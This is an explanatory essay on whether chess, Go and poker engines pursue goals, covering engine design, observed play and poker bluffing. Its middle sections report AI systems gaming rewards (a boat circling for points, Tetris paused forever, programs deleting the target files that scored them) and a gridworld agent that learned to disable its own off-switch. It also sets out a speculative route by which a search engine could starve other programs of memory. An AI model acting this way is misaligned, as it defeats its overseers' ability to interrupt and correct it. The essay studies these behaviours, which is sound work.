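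Shah, in the post on coherence arguments, says that an agent maximising an explicitly represented utility function would usually show goal-driven behaviour, because people can only write such a function down if it is fairly simple. Stockfish's checkmate rule is a simple function of this kind. In most positions, however, the search finds no mate, and the choice of move depends on the neural network's estimates. The objective shaped those estimates during training, but the network's code contains no reference to checkmate.

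An AlphaZero-type program uses its rule for scoring finished games in both search and training. When a search path reaches the end of the game, the program uses the exact result instead of the network's estimate. Training adjusts the network's value output to predict the results of finished games, so the network also contains a learned approximation of the objective.

The difference matters when someone changes what counts as winning, as it did for Shah's two tic-tac-toe programs. In one simple game, two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A program can search this game to the end. If the rule changes so that whoever takes the last counter loses, a programmer only has to change the value of an empty pile.

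| Counters facing the player to move | If the last counter wins | If the last counter loses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Has lost | Has won |
| 1 | Wins | Loses |
| 2 | Wins | Wins by taking 1 |
| 3 | Loses | Wins by taking 2 |
| 4 | Wins by taking 1 | Loses |
| 5 | Wins by taking 2 | Wins by taking 1 |

With five counters left, the search program takes two under the old rule. After the rule changes, it takes one on its next turn, without practice, because it recalculates every row from the new value in the top row. A policy network trained under the old rule would keep taking two until someone retrained it on games played under the new rule.

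As the example of the reversed checkmate score showed, chess engines fall in between, because their searches seldom reach the end of the game. AlphaZero's designers used one training method for chess, shogi and Go but trained a separate network for each game.

A trained network can cope badly with even a small change. In one experiment in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) trained two agents for a million steps to cross a bridge over lava in a small grid of cells, then moved the bridge by one cell. A safe crossing would have earned about 40 points, but the agents averaged −72.5 and −78.5, and some ran straight at the lava or bumped into the same wall until time ran out. The networks were tiny, and the layout changed rather than the goal, so the experiment supports only the general point that a learned habit doesn't update itself when the situation changes.

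### Could a tree search interfere with its own computer?

This account of the interface relies on what Leike and colleagues call the "dualistic" assumption, that an agent and its environment are separate and affect each other only through the specified observations and actions. They point out that this is false of any real program, because the computer that runs it is part of the world. An engine, for example, uses memory, processor time and electricity whichever move it sends.

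Readers of Shah's post argued about whether this could matter for a game engine. One noted that chess and Go programs had become superhuman without ever shutting down other programs to free up computing power, and thought any theory of goal-directed AI ought to explain why. Another thought a tree search could never discover that tactic, though a program produced by evolution might.

A third reader disagreed and described how it could happen. A large search tree takes up a lot of memory, and the programmer might forget to limit it or set the limit wrongly. When a computer runs out of memory, the operating system shuts down a program to free some up, and it doesn't always pick the one responsible. If it shuts down another program instead, the search can use the freed memory to grow a larger tree, which gives better moves. In AlphaZero, the neural network influences whether the tree grows wide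 or deep. Over many training games, the network could come to favour very wide searches early in a game, because these fill the memory, cause other programs to be shut down and so improve play in the rest of the game. This could happen even though the engine would have no information about other programs and no command for closing them.

The reader admitted that in AlphaZero the benefit might be lost among random errors in the value estimates, but thought a benefit was more likely in designs where the network directly controls how the search tree grows.

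The sceptic replied that the story depends entirely on how one program stores its tree and how one operating system handles a shortage. A programmer who thought about memory could prevent the problem with a simple cap on memory use, but one who relied on theorems about utility maximisers would probably overlook it. On this view, people should read source code instead of debating what "goal-directed" means. Someone else suggested that engines might do such things if they ran long enough. The sceptic asked what mechanism would lead Deep Blue to do so.

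AlphaZero's training makes this scenario unlikely for that program. Each search in training stops after 800 cycles, so the tree stays small. Both players in a self-play game use the same network, so if they shared a machine, extra memory would also help the opponent. The policy output is trained to match the search's visit counts, which doesn't directly reward habits that make later searches larger. The scenario needs a different design, with no effective memory limit and with training that favours whatever wins matches. Such a design is possible, and an old student project came close to it.

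### Agents that got past the intended rules

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects anecdotes from researchers who breed programs by mutation and selection. In one, students in a 1997 graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. Most wrote ordinary search programs, but one evolved a neural network. The network took the board as input and produced the coordinates of its move, and the encoding allowed coordinates an enormous distance away. Networks that opened with such a move won many games because opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited.

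The move was legal, since the board had no edge. The network had no information about any program's memory, and nothing in the anecdote suggests that it represented a crash. Selecting for wins was enough to link the move to the crash. A chess engine can't do the same because a chessboard has only 64 squares, though a badly written opponent might still crash on an unusual but legal move.

The other well-known cases come from video games and simulations between 2013 and 2019. Their agents are primitive by current standards.

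*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that plays Nintendo games. The program inferred a notion of progress from a short recording of a person playing, without being given a definition of winning. It did this by finding lexicographic orderings of memory locations whose values tended to rise. A lexicographic ordering compares values the way people compare times of day, hours first and minutes only if the hours are equal. The program then searched for sequences of button presses that raised these values, testing them in an emulator, a simulated console that it could rewind.

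The program could press the pause button. In Tetris, it stacked the pieces badly, then paused the game just before the pile reached the top and never resumed. Every other button led to a lost game and worse values in memory, while pausing kept the values unchanged. Chess engines have no such button, but if UCI had a command that suspended the game indefinitely, and a programmer added it to the search as a move worth a draw, Stockfish would use it in every lost position.

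OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, using the game's score as the reward and expecting a high score to mean a well-run race. According to *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016), the game gave points for hitting targets along the course but did not directly reward progress. The agent could steer freely, and it found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored 20% more than human players on average.

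DeepMind (2020) explains the boat's behaviour as a problem of reward shaping, which means giving an agent points along the way to make a task easier to learn. Such points can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based". In the simplest version, the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), and moving from s to s′ earns Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Around any closed loop these differences add up to zero, so circling earns nothing. In the lagoon, the boat earned points from the targets on every lap and never lost any. Leike and colleagues built a small environment with the same flaw, in which a boat gets 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction and loses none for backing off again. Both of their agents learned to move back and forth in place.

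Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, evolved neural networks to play Atari games. Their networks saw the screen and controlled the joystick, and the game score decided which of them contributed to the next generation. In Q\*bert, a player is supposed to hop across all the platforms of a level and move on to the next. One network instead lured an enemy into jumping off the edge after it, over and over. By Chrabaszcz and colleagues' account, each jump cost it a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for a new one. (*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* has a different version, in which the game failed to count the lost life.)

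Another network completed the first level and then jumped around, seemingly at random. The platforms blinked, the game didn't advance, and the score climbed to nearly a million. The previous record was around 24,000. Even the game's original developers hadn't known about this bug. But the same network, with the same parameters, scored low in 22 of 30 test games that differed only in how they began. Whatever it had learned about the bug was fragile, and assuming that it played to exploit the bug would have been a poor way to predict its behaviour in most of those games.

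The last case is a game of hide-and-seek that Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2019. They rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them. The agents could move around a simulated room and grab or lock boxes and ramps. After the hiders learned to build shelters, the seekers learned to use a ramp to climb onto a box, then ride the box across the room and over the shelter's walls. The designers had not foreseen this move, which worked because the simulator let an agent push itself along even when it was standing on something it was holding.

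In all five cases, the agent increased the quantity that its designers had rewarded or that it had inferred, using only the outputs they had given it. Only the tic-tac-toe network affected a program other than the game itself. Broader outputs allowed more drastic results. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* also describes an experiment in which researchers evolved computer programs and scored them by how closely their output matched a set of target files. One program deleted the target files, and the scoring routine then gave it and all its competitors full marks. The programs could delete files because they ran as ordinary code on a computer.

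### An off-switch inside the training environment

None of these agents could reach an off-switch. Leike and colleagues built one into a gridworld to see how agents trained there would behave. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point for every step, up to 100 steps. The direct route goes through a cell that holds the agent in place until the episode ends half of the time. A button elsewhere on the grid disables this interruption, but reaching it makes the route longer.

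*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the test for newer agents, gives the lengths as 8 steps for the direct route and 12 for the route with the button. An uninterrupted agent earns 42 points by the direct route and 38 by the longer one, while an interrupted agent earns −100. The direct route therefore earns −29 on average (half of 42 plus half of −100), so an agent that maximises its reward will press the button. The designers would prefer an agent that neither avoids nor seeks interruption. They measured this with a separate score that is hidden from the agent and counts only uninterrupted episodes. On that score, the direct route is better by 4 points.

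Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of agent in the same world with the same rewards. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow ignored the interruptions. The difference came from how they learn. A2C judges its behaviour by what actually happens when it acts, including in episodes that end in an interruption, so it rates the direct route poorly. Rainbow estimates how much reward each action would bring if the best actions followed it. When it tries to go left from the interruption cell and the mechanism makes it go up instead, it stays where it is and records the action as "up". The lost points lower its estimate for going up, but its estimate for going left stays as high as if interruptions never happened.

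The result depends on which move Rainbow records. Leike and colleagues had to change their code slightly so that Rainbow recorded the move it was made to take rather than the one it had chosen.

The same property did harm in another of their tests. The agent could pick up a flask of whisky for 5 extra points, but it then moved at random most of the time and had trouble reaching its goal. Rainbow drank the whisky because it estimated future rewards as if it would act perfectly afterwards. When the researchers gave it a learning rule based on its actual later behaviour, it learned to walk around the flask. So in this case, the agent's indifference to interruption came from a general failure to account for what would really happen next.

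An agent can also pass the off-switch test by accident. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) found specification gaming by language models in the same gridworlds. It also reports that one model had an almost perfect safety score because it mistook the interruption cell for an item to collect.

The A2C agent was far less competent than any chess engine. Its network had two hidden layers of 100 units, and it had to learn a route of a dozen steps using four possible moves. It disabled its off-switch because it could reach the button that did so, and training repeatedly gave it less reward when it didn't press that button. Stockfish is superhuman at chess but doesn't try to disable an off-switch. In this comparison, the difference comes from what the builders let each program perceive, change and be rewarded for, and has little to do with competence.

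### What the design settles

People on both sides of the dispute agree that chess engines are harmless, but they give different reasons. In the comments on *Chess bots do not have goals*, a MIRI staff member who worked on *The Problem* says that chess systems do pursue goals but are safe because their range of outputs is small. Someone could list every possible output in advance and check that none is dangerous, which nobody can do for a general system. The poster replies that the narrowness of the training matters more. The poster thinks a language model trained to play chess could become good at it without developing a desire to win, because the training would never reward one.

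Neither reason is quite right. AlphaZero chooses each chess move from a list of 4,672, and a language model chooses each piece of a word from a list only about twenty times longer, perhaps 100,000. The important difference is what people connect the outputs to, and what a long series of them can do there. The tic-tac-toe network sent only legal coordinates, and checking them for danger would have missed the crash unless the checker also knew how the opponents stored their boards. Narrow training didn't prevent interference either. A2C learned to interfere in the off-switch gridworld, which is an extremely narrow training environment.

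An engine's design can rule out certain behaviour. If an engine gets no information about the off-switch, has no output that affects the switch, and was never trained in a setting where its moves affected the switch, it cannot learn or plan to protect it. This is much better evidence than a long record of games in which the engine did not resist being switched off. But it is only as good as the description of the hardware and software. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes how Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a chip to tell two signals apart. When he disabled the parts of the chip that were not connected to the working circuit, it performed worse. The circuit had been using some electromagnetic influence between parts that were unconnected in its description.

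The same facts make an engine poor evidence about systems with more access to the world. Stockfish has never resisted being switched off, but it has never been able to, so we can't infer from its record what a similar search would do if its tree included the off switch. Steve Omohundro's imagined chess robot, which resists being unplugged, has the knowledge and physical abilities that Stockfish lacks.

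A trained network's design also doesn't show whether the network represents a goal. Stockfish's source code contains the checkmate rule, but the code for Leela's network specifies only its layers and how they connect. The numbers that determine its moves come from training and are not part of the design.

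## Observed play: how chess and Go engines pursue a win

The games of Leela and most other strong engines are public. These games give the most evidence about an engine's goal in positions where different goals require different moves.

Go has many such positions. At the end of a game, each player counts the points they have occupied or surrounded, and the player who moved second typically gets 7.5 extra points as compensation. The half point rules out draws and makes half a point the smallest possible winning margin. A player who is ahead can try to win by more or give up points to make the win safer.

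In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. When it was ahead, it often played soft moves, which gave away points for no visible benefit. Some professionals thought Lee had been doing well in the early games until play turned against him late on. A Future of Life Institute commentary published during the match suggested that they may have misread the board, because AlphaGo "doesn't care how many points it wins by" and could have been winning all along while the score looked close.

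In 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, by half a point. Okun, who reported from the event in China, wrote that the program had let Ke get that close. DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis gave the same explanation, according to Tom's Hardware's *'AlphaGo' AI Scores Narrow Win Against Ke Jie, World's Top 'Go' Player*. DeepMind had trained AlphaGo to maximise its chance of winning rather than its margin of victory.

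This objective leads to soft moves in two ways. Sometimes a move that gives up points also removes a risk. At other times, every sensible move wins, and the objective doesn't favor a 2.5-point win over a 1.5-point win. So an observer who assumes that AlphaGo is trying to get as many points as possible will predict its endgames badly. If the observer assumes instead that it is only trying to win, they will expect soft moves but often can't say which one it will play.

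### A choice between a large win and a safe one

Suppose one move wins by 20 points with probability 0.97 and another wins by half a point with probability 0.99. If a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, the first move has an expected value of 0.94 (0.97 − 0.03) and the second 0.98 (0.99 − 0.01). A program that maximises its chance of winning plays the second move.

KataGo may not. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, explains that he added a term for the score to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for playing handicap games. Its search maximises the average of

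utility = result + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀) ÷ b)

where the result is +1 or −1, x is the final margin, x₀ is the margin the network predicts when the search begins, and b is the width of the board. The constant c sets how much the score matters. Wu started KataGo's main training run with c at 0.5 and lowered it to 0.4 after two days.

Let c be 0.5, the board 19 points wide and the predicted margin 10 points, and suppose that any loss is by half a point. The score term then adds 0.154 for the 20-point win, and subtracts 0.148 for the half-point win and 0.161 for a loss. (The real program averages the term over a bell curve of possible scores.)

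| Move | Chance of winning | Value from the result alone | Value with the score term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins by 20 points | 0.97 | 0.94 | 1.08 |
| Wins by half a point | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

The score term reverses the choice. With these numbers, KataGo would still choose the large win if the chance of achieving it were only 87%. But the term always stays between −0.5 and +0.5, so KataGo values the narrowest certain win above any certain loss.

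Most people would say that AlphaGo and KataGo are both trying to win. In positions like this one, their moves follow the more exact objectives their builders wrote down, which is good evidence that both are goal-directed within the game.

### Leela's slow wins

Leela used to be slow to finish won games. In the forum thread *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?*, a user reported that version 0.24.1 outplayed Stockfish 11 in the middlegame, then gave away pieces in endgames it was winning. In chess, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. The user said Leela played these endgames well only when a draw under this rule was close, as if it were "torturing the losing side".

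The timing suggests that Leela could have won earlier, since a program that lacked the technique would be unlikely to find it just before the deadline. It probably delayed because its search rated nearly every move as a win and didn't favor quick wins. AlphaZero doesn't play the fastest win either. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) attribute this to DeepMind training it without discounting, which would have made later rewards worth less. Stockfish ranks quick mates above slow ones, so it avoids the problem, at least after it has found a mate.

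A poster in *Leela and the curse of not finishing a won match cleanly* argued that Leela would learn to mate sooner if the rules scored faster wins more highly, with 1 point for winning in 100 moves, 1.1 for winning in 90, and so on. Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) introduced a less drastic remedy, a "moves left" output that predicts how much longer the game will last, so that the search can take the shorter of two winning routes. In the project's settings for a recent Top Chess Engine Championship final, the preference for shorter wins applies only once the evaluation passes 0.8 on a scale from −1 to +1.

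The change was partly cosmetic. Replying to *Does someone have any ideas how to improve the endgame play?* (2020), the programmer Dietrich Kappe said that the results were already good and only the "aesthetics" were not.

### Sub-goals and sacrifices

Strong chess engines usually try to win material, give their pieces room to move and keep their king safe. These are instrumental sub-goals, which a player pursues because they help achieve another goal, here winning the game. If an engine pursues them only for that reason, it should abandon them whenever they conflict with winning.

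A sacrifice is the simplest case. Suppose White can give up the queen, worth about nine pawns, and force checkmate three moves later. An evaluation made just after Black takes the queen would probably be terrible for White. But the search continues to the checkmate, which scores far higher than any count of material, so the engine gives up the queen. When no mate is in reach, material usually counts for a lot.

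Nobody gave AlphaZero any piece values, so Tomašev and colleagues estimated them from 10,000 fast games it played against itself. They fitted a simple formula that predicts the result from the difference in the number of each type of piece, and expressed the weights in pawns. They also trained AlphaZero from scratch under each of nine altered sets of rules and repeated the calculation. The table gives some of their estimates.

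| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| No castling | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| Forcing stalemate wins | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Pawns may advance two squares from anywhere | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawns may also move sideways | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

The values for ordinary chess are close to those beginners learn: 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. When pawns can move sideways, they become much more useful, and a knight is worth less than two of them. AlphaZero played accordingly, often exchanging a knight or bishop for two pawns, which is usually a bad trade in ordinary chess. Under another rule that lets players capture their own pieces, it sometimes did so to open lines for an attack or to help its king escape a mating net.

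Most of the nine changes affect which moves are legal, not the objective. They show that AlphaZero's sub-goals depend on what helps it win under the rules it trained on. Only one changes what counts as winning, by making stalemate, where the player to move is not in check but has no legal move, a win for the player who forces it instead of a draw. All four pieces then lose value relative to the pawn. This may be because an extra pawn now wins some endgames that used to be drawn, but the evidence is weak. The rook's value also fell considerably when the researchers abolished castling, which leaves the objective unchanged, and the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, who worked on the study, judged that the stalemate rule had little effect outside certain endgames.

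The fitted values only describe how piece counts relate to results. The network may calculate nothing of the kind.

### Traps for weaker opponents

On ordinary settings, an engine generally does not bait a weak opponent, because both minimax and a long Monte Carlo search in effect assume that the opponent will reply well.

Assuming that the opponent will play perfectly hurts an engine in odds chess, where the stronger player starts without a piece. Against perfect play, a side without its queen loses whatever it does. When a forum user remarked that Leela's odds programs don't play the strongest moves, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman (2025), in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, replied that a lost position has no strongest moves. In such a position, the engine does better to choose a move that its particular opponent is likely to answer wrongly.

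*The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) describes a "contempt" setting in Leela Chess Zero, where the user enters the rating difference between the players. The program then adjusts its estimated chances of a win, draw and loss throughout the search. For knight odds, the developers suggested a rating of 2700 and an advantage of 250 points. The setting doesn't change the policy output, so they recommend searching at least 10,000 positions for the full effect. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler found that it worked very well in odds games, where keeping the position tense matters much more than playing the best moves. Leela often has to sacrifice a pawn or two, on top of the piece it starts without, to create winning chances.

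Volunteers then trained networks for odds games. In the training games, Leela played a knight down, using contempt, against an engine that imitated strong human play (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*). One of these networks beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman at knight odds with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses, in games of 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move.

Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, later changed the search itself. He noticed that Leela's results at queen odds got worse when it searched too far, because the search settled on nearly perfect replies from the opponent. At each position where the opponent is to move, his method searches normally until the position has been visited a set number of times. It then fixes each reply's share of those visits and picks later replies at random in those proportions. This lets the engine keep improving its own moves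 against a simulated opponent that can still make mistakes.

Suppose White has no queen and is considering two moves. A quiet move is worth −0.90 whatever Black does. A trap is worth −0.95 if Black finds the refutation and +0.60 if Black plays the natural reply. A long ordinary search sends nearly all of Black's visits to the refutation, so the trap's value falls towards −0.95 and White plays the quiet move. If Joshi's method fixes the shares of visits at 70% for the refutation and 30% for the natural reply, the trap is worth 0.7 × −0.95 + 0.3 × 0.60, or about −0.49. That is better than −0.90, so White sets the trap.

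Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

With ordinary search, the engine did almost ten percentage points worse when it looked at 25 times as many positions, because it was calculating more accurately how to play against a different opponent from the one it faced.

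Very strong players now lose to these programs from positions that were long considered easy wins. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world, drew a match at queen odds with very little time on the clock. Nakamura lost 14–2 at knight odds and 9.5–4.5 at rook odds in blitz games, where each player has a few minutes.

More time helps the humans. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 games at rook odds in which the humans had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played at blitz speed. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Against the titled players, the strongest of whom was an international master rated 2463, it won 9, drew 5 and lost 3. Its wins usually came from keeping the position so complicated that its opponent eventually missed something. In every game it lost,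 its opponent's accuracy was at least 97%, as measured by Stockfish.

In early 2026, Kaufman, who runs the odds programs on his home computers, offered $300 to the first titled player to outscore Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games. Leela started each game without its queen, and its opponent started without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, whose official blitz rating is over 2700, won the prize with a total score of 20–14. The next best result was 25–32, by an international master.

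Engines can bait weaker opponents very well when people supply a model of the opponent, in the form of a rating difference, a visit limit or a set of training games. In Jerusalem, Leela in effect played as if each opponent was strong enough to score 50% at the given odds. It therefore often allowed an early draw by repetition when the opening went badly, even against players it would probably have beaten later, whereas a human hustler would have noticed that they were weak and played on. Kaufman thinks this explains why Leela's performance rating was higher against the titled players, who tended to turn the draws down.

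### Goals that no game can tell apart

An observer can distinguish AlphaGo's objective from KataGo's because they favour different moves in some positions. But many other pairs of objectives favour the same moves in every position. For example, changing the zero point or unit of a utility function leaves every preference the same. Go has only two results, so a program that assigns a win a utility of 1 will play the same moves as a program that assigns it a million.

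Even different objectives can be hard to tell apart in practice. In the example with the 20-point win, KataGo would make the same choice for any value of c above about 0.07. An observer could infer from that move that the score affects KataGo's choice, but not whether c is 0.1 or 0.5. Estimating c more precisely would take many positions with closer trade-offs.

Observing more games can't distinguish between goals that differ only away from the board. An engine might be trying to win, to make the host program record a win, or to win so that its developers will keep using it. In ordinary play, all three goals lead to the same legal move in every position. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, so an observer can always invent more goals that fit. The observer can reasonably prefer the simplest one, but that preference doesn't come from the moves. Game records also reveal little about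 conflicts inside a network, such as the tendencies towards safe play that researchers have found in Leela.

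## Poker programs: bluffing by calculation

A poker player bluffs by betting as though bad cards were good, and wins if everyone else folds, or gives up the hand. Poker programs bluff very well, and surveys of AI risk cite this as an example of machines that have learned to deceive. A bluff looks like evidence of a goal about another player's beliefs. To tell whether it is, we need to know how a program decides to bluff, and the makers of the strongest programs have published their methods.

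### Why hidden cards change the problem

A chess engine looks for the best move in the current position. In poker there is often no best move, because "the value of an action depends on the probability it is played", as Brown and Sandholm (2017) put it in their paper on the poker program Libratus. Opponents learn to fold to every bet if a player bets only with strong cards, and to call (match the bet to see the cards) if the player bluffs with every weak hand.

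*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) shows that a chess-style search fails even at rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the first player chooses in secret and searches one move ahead, assuming the opponent will pick each option a third of the time. All three options then have a value of zero, so the search has no reason not to choose rock every time. An opponent who notices will play paper every time and win.

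A poker program therefore needs a strategy, which assigns a probability to every action in every situation the player could face. Two situations count as the same if the player can't tell them apart, such as when they differ only in the opponent's cards. Game theorists call such a group an information set.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, with each option equally likely. In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, a player who uses an equilibrium strategy won't lose on average, whatever the opponent does, as long as the two take turns in any seat that has an advantage.

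### A bluffing game small enough to solve by hand

Suppose there is one chip in the pot. One player, the bettor, looks at a card that is equally likely to be a sure winner or a sure loser. The bettor can bet one chip or check, which means not betting. After a check, the players compare hands and the stronger hand wins the pot. After a bet, the other player, who hasn't seen the card, can fold or call by adding a chip. The table shows how many chips the bettor gains or loses from this point on.

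| Bettor's card | Check | Bet, and the other player folds | Bet, and the other player calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Loser | 0 | +1 | −1 |

The bettor should always bet with the winning card, because a bet never earns less than a check and sometimes earns more. The losing card is harder to play. If the bettor never bluffs, the caller can safely fold to every bet, and the bettor earns an average of 0.5 chips per hand. If the bettor always bluffs, the caller can call every bet. The bettor then wins two chips half the time and loses one chip half the time, which also averages 0.5 chips per hand.

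At equilibrium, the bettor bluffs with half the losing cards. In every four hands, on average, the bettor bets twice with a winning card and bluffs once, so a third of all bets are bluffs. A caller loses one chip two times out of three and wins two chips the other time, for an average of zero, the same as folding.

The caller calls half the time, so a bluff is equally likely to win one chip or lose one. On average it earns zero, the same as checking. If the caller called less often, bluffing would be profitable and the bettor would do it with every losing card, whereas if the caller called more often, the bettor would never bluff.

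Bluffing is still profitable because the caller can no longer fold to every bet, which raises the winning cards' average earnings to 1.5 chips. The bettor's average over both cards rises from 0.5 to 0.75 chips. The frequencies depend only on the sizes of the pot and the bet, so we can calculate them without considering whether either player believes the other is honest.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

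Nobody can solve real poker by hand like this. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced the standard method, counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). According to Brown and Sandholm, by 2019 every competitive program for Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker, had used some version of CFR for at least six years.

A CFR program plays against itself for many rounds and keeps a running total, called the regret, for each action at each information set. Regret here means the difference between two payoffs, not a feeling.

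In the first round, the program gives every available action the same probability. It then works out what each action would have earned at each information set if everything else about both strategies had stayed the same. From this it subtracts what the current strategy earned there on average. It multiplies the difference by the probability that the deal and the opponent's choices would lead to that situation if the player were trying to reach it. ("Counterfactual" refers to this last supposition.) The program adds the result to the action's total, and chooses its probabilities for the next round by a rule called regret matching:

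probability of action a = R⁺(a) ÷ sum of R⁺(b) over all available actions b

Here R⁺(a) is the total regret for action a if that total is positive, and zero otherwise. If no action has a positive total, the program goes back to equal probabilities.

In the small bluffing game, the first seven rounds go as follows. From the second round on, the bettor always bets with a winner.

| Round | Chance of bluffing with a loser | Chance of calling a bet |
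|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 25% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% |
| 7 | 67% | 0% |

The caller's change after round 3 shows how the update works. After two rounds, the caller's regret totals are +0.125 for calling and −0.125 for folding. In round 3, the bettor never bluffs and the caller calls every bet. The bettor now bets only with winning cards, so the caller faces a bet half the time and loses a chip each time it calls. Folding would have lost nothing, so its regret is 0 − (−1), or 1, multiplied by the 0.5 chance of facing a bet. The regret for calling is zero because the caller already calls every bet. The new totals are 0.125 for calling and 0.375 for folding, so the chance of calling in round 4 is 0.125 ÷ 0.5, or 25%.

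The strategies swing back and forth because each player keeps correcting for what the other was just doing. In this game, their averages over all the rounds settle at bluffing with half the losing cards and calling half the bets. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that if each player's average regret is below a small number ε, the average strategies are within 2ε of an equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain more than 2ε by switching. They also prove that the average regret stays within a limit that halves whenever the number of rounds quadruples.

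They tried the method on two-player limit hold'em, where the rules fix the size of each bet. They grouped similar hands together to shrink the game from almost 10¹⁸ states to about 1.6 × 10¹², then ran two billion rounds in less than 14 days on four processors. Within the simplified game, the best possible opponent could win only 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand from the program, whereas a player who always folds loses 750 thousandths. In 2015, a team that included two of the same researchers, Michael Johanson and Michael Bowling, came so close to an exact solution of the full two-player limit game that, according to *Heads-up limit hold'em poker is solved* (Newall, 2018), nobody could beat the program in a lifetime of play.

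The update in counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) uses only payoffs and probabilities. The program learns to bluff because, in some rounds, betting with a losing card would have earned more than checking. An opponent's fold has the same value in this update whether the opponent was fooled or chose at random.

### Libratus and Pluribus

Libratus plays two-player no-limit hold'em, where players can bet any amount up to all their chips. The game has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, so Brown and Sandholm first used CFR to solve a simplified version. They call that solution the blueprint. Later in each hand, Libratus solves a more detailed version of the rest of the hand.

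Pluribus plays six-player poker and searches only a few moves ahead. Where the search stops, each player is modelled as able to finish the hand in one of four ways: by following the blueprint, or a version of it biased towards folding, calling or raising. This avoids the mistake in the rock-paper-scissors example, because a predictable strategy would do badly against an opponent who could switch between these four.

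Professionals played Libratus one-on-one. They played Pluribus either with five humans at the table or with a single human against five copies of the program. Win rates are measured in thousandths of a big blind (a standard forced bet) per hand.

| | Libratus | Pluribus against five humans | Five copies of Pluribus against one human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 4 | 13, in rotation | 2 |
| Hands | 120,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
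| Program's win rate | 147 | 48 | 32 |
| Standard error | about 40 | 25 | 15 |

The table's standard error for Libratus follows from Brown and Sandholm's p-value of 0.0002 if the hands were independent. Pluribus's lead over the five humans is just under two standard errors, so the size of the lead is quite uncertain, but Pluribus won in both formats. Facebook AI's *Pluribus first AI to beat pros in 6-player poker* puts the lead at about $5 a hand if each chip were worth a dollar.

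Pluribus needed far less computing than Libratus. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019), Libratus used about 15 million core-hours (a core-hour is one processor core running for an hour) to develop its strategy and 1,400 cores during play. Pluribus used 12,400 core-hours and 28 cores. Brown and Sandholm estimated that renting enough computing to produce Pluribus's blueprint would cost about $144.

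Darren Elias, one of the professionals who lost to Pluribus, thought its main strength was mixing its actions at random in the right proportions, which most people can't do consistently.

Neither program modeled its opponents' habits to exploit them. Pluribus plays a fixed strategy and has no information about who is at the table, so its five copies could not deliberately team up against the human. Libratus did change during its 20-day match. Each night, it calculated better responses to some of the bet sizes that its opponents had used most in the first betting round and that its blueprint didn't include. Most of these new responses would help against any opponent. One kind was more tailored, and Libratus used it only against an opponent who chose the corresponding bet size most of the time.

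Brown and Sandholm avoided exploiting opponents because a strategy that exploits an opponent's weakness can usually be exploited itself. In the small bluffing game, a bettor who notices that the caller always folds can bluff every time and earn 1 chip per hand. A program that follows the equilibrium strategy bluffs with only half its losing cards and earns 0.75. But if the caller starts calling every bet, the program still earns 0.75, while the bettor who always bluffs drops to 0.5.

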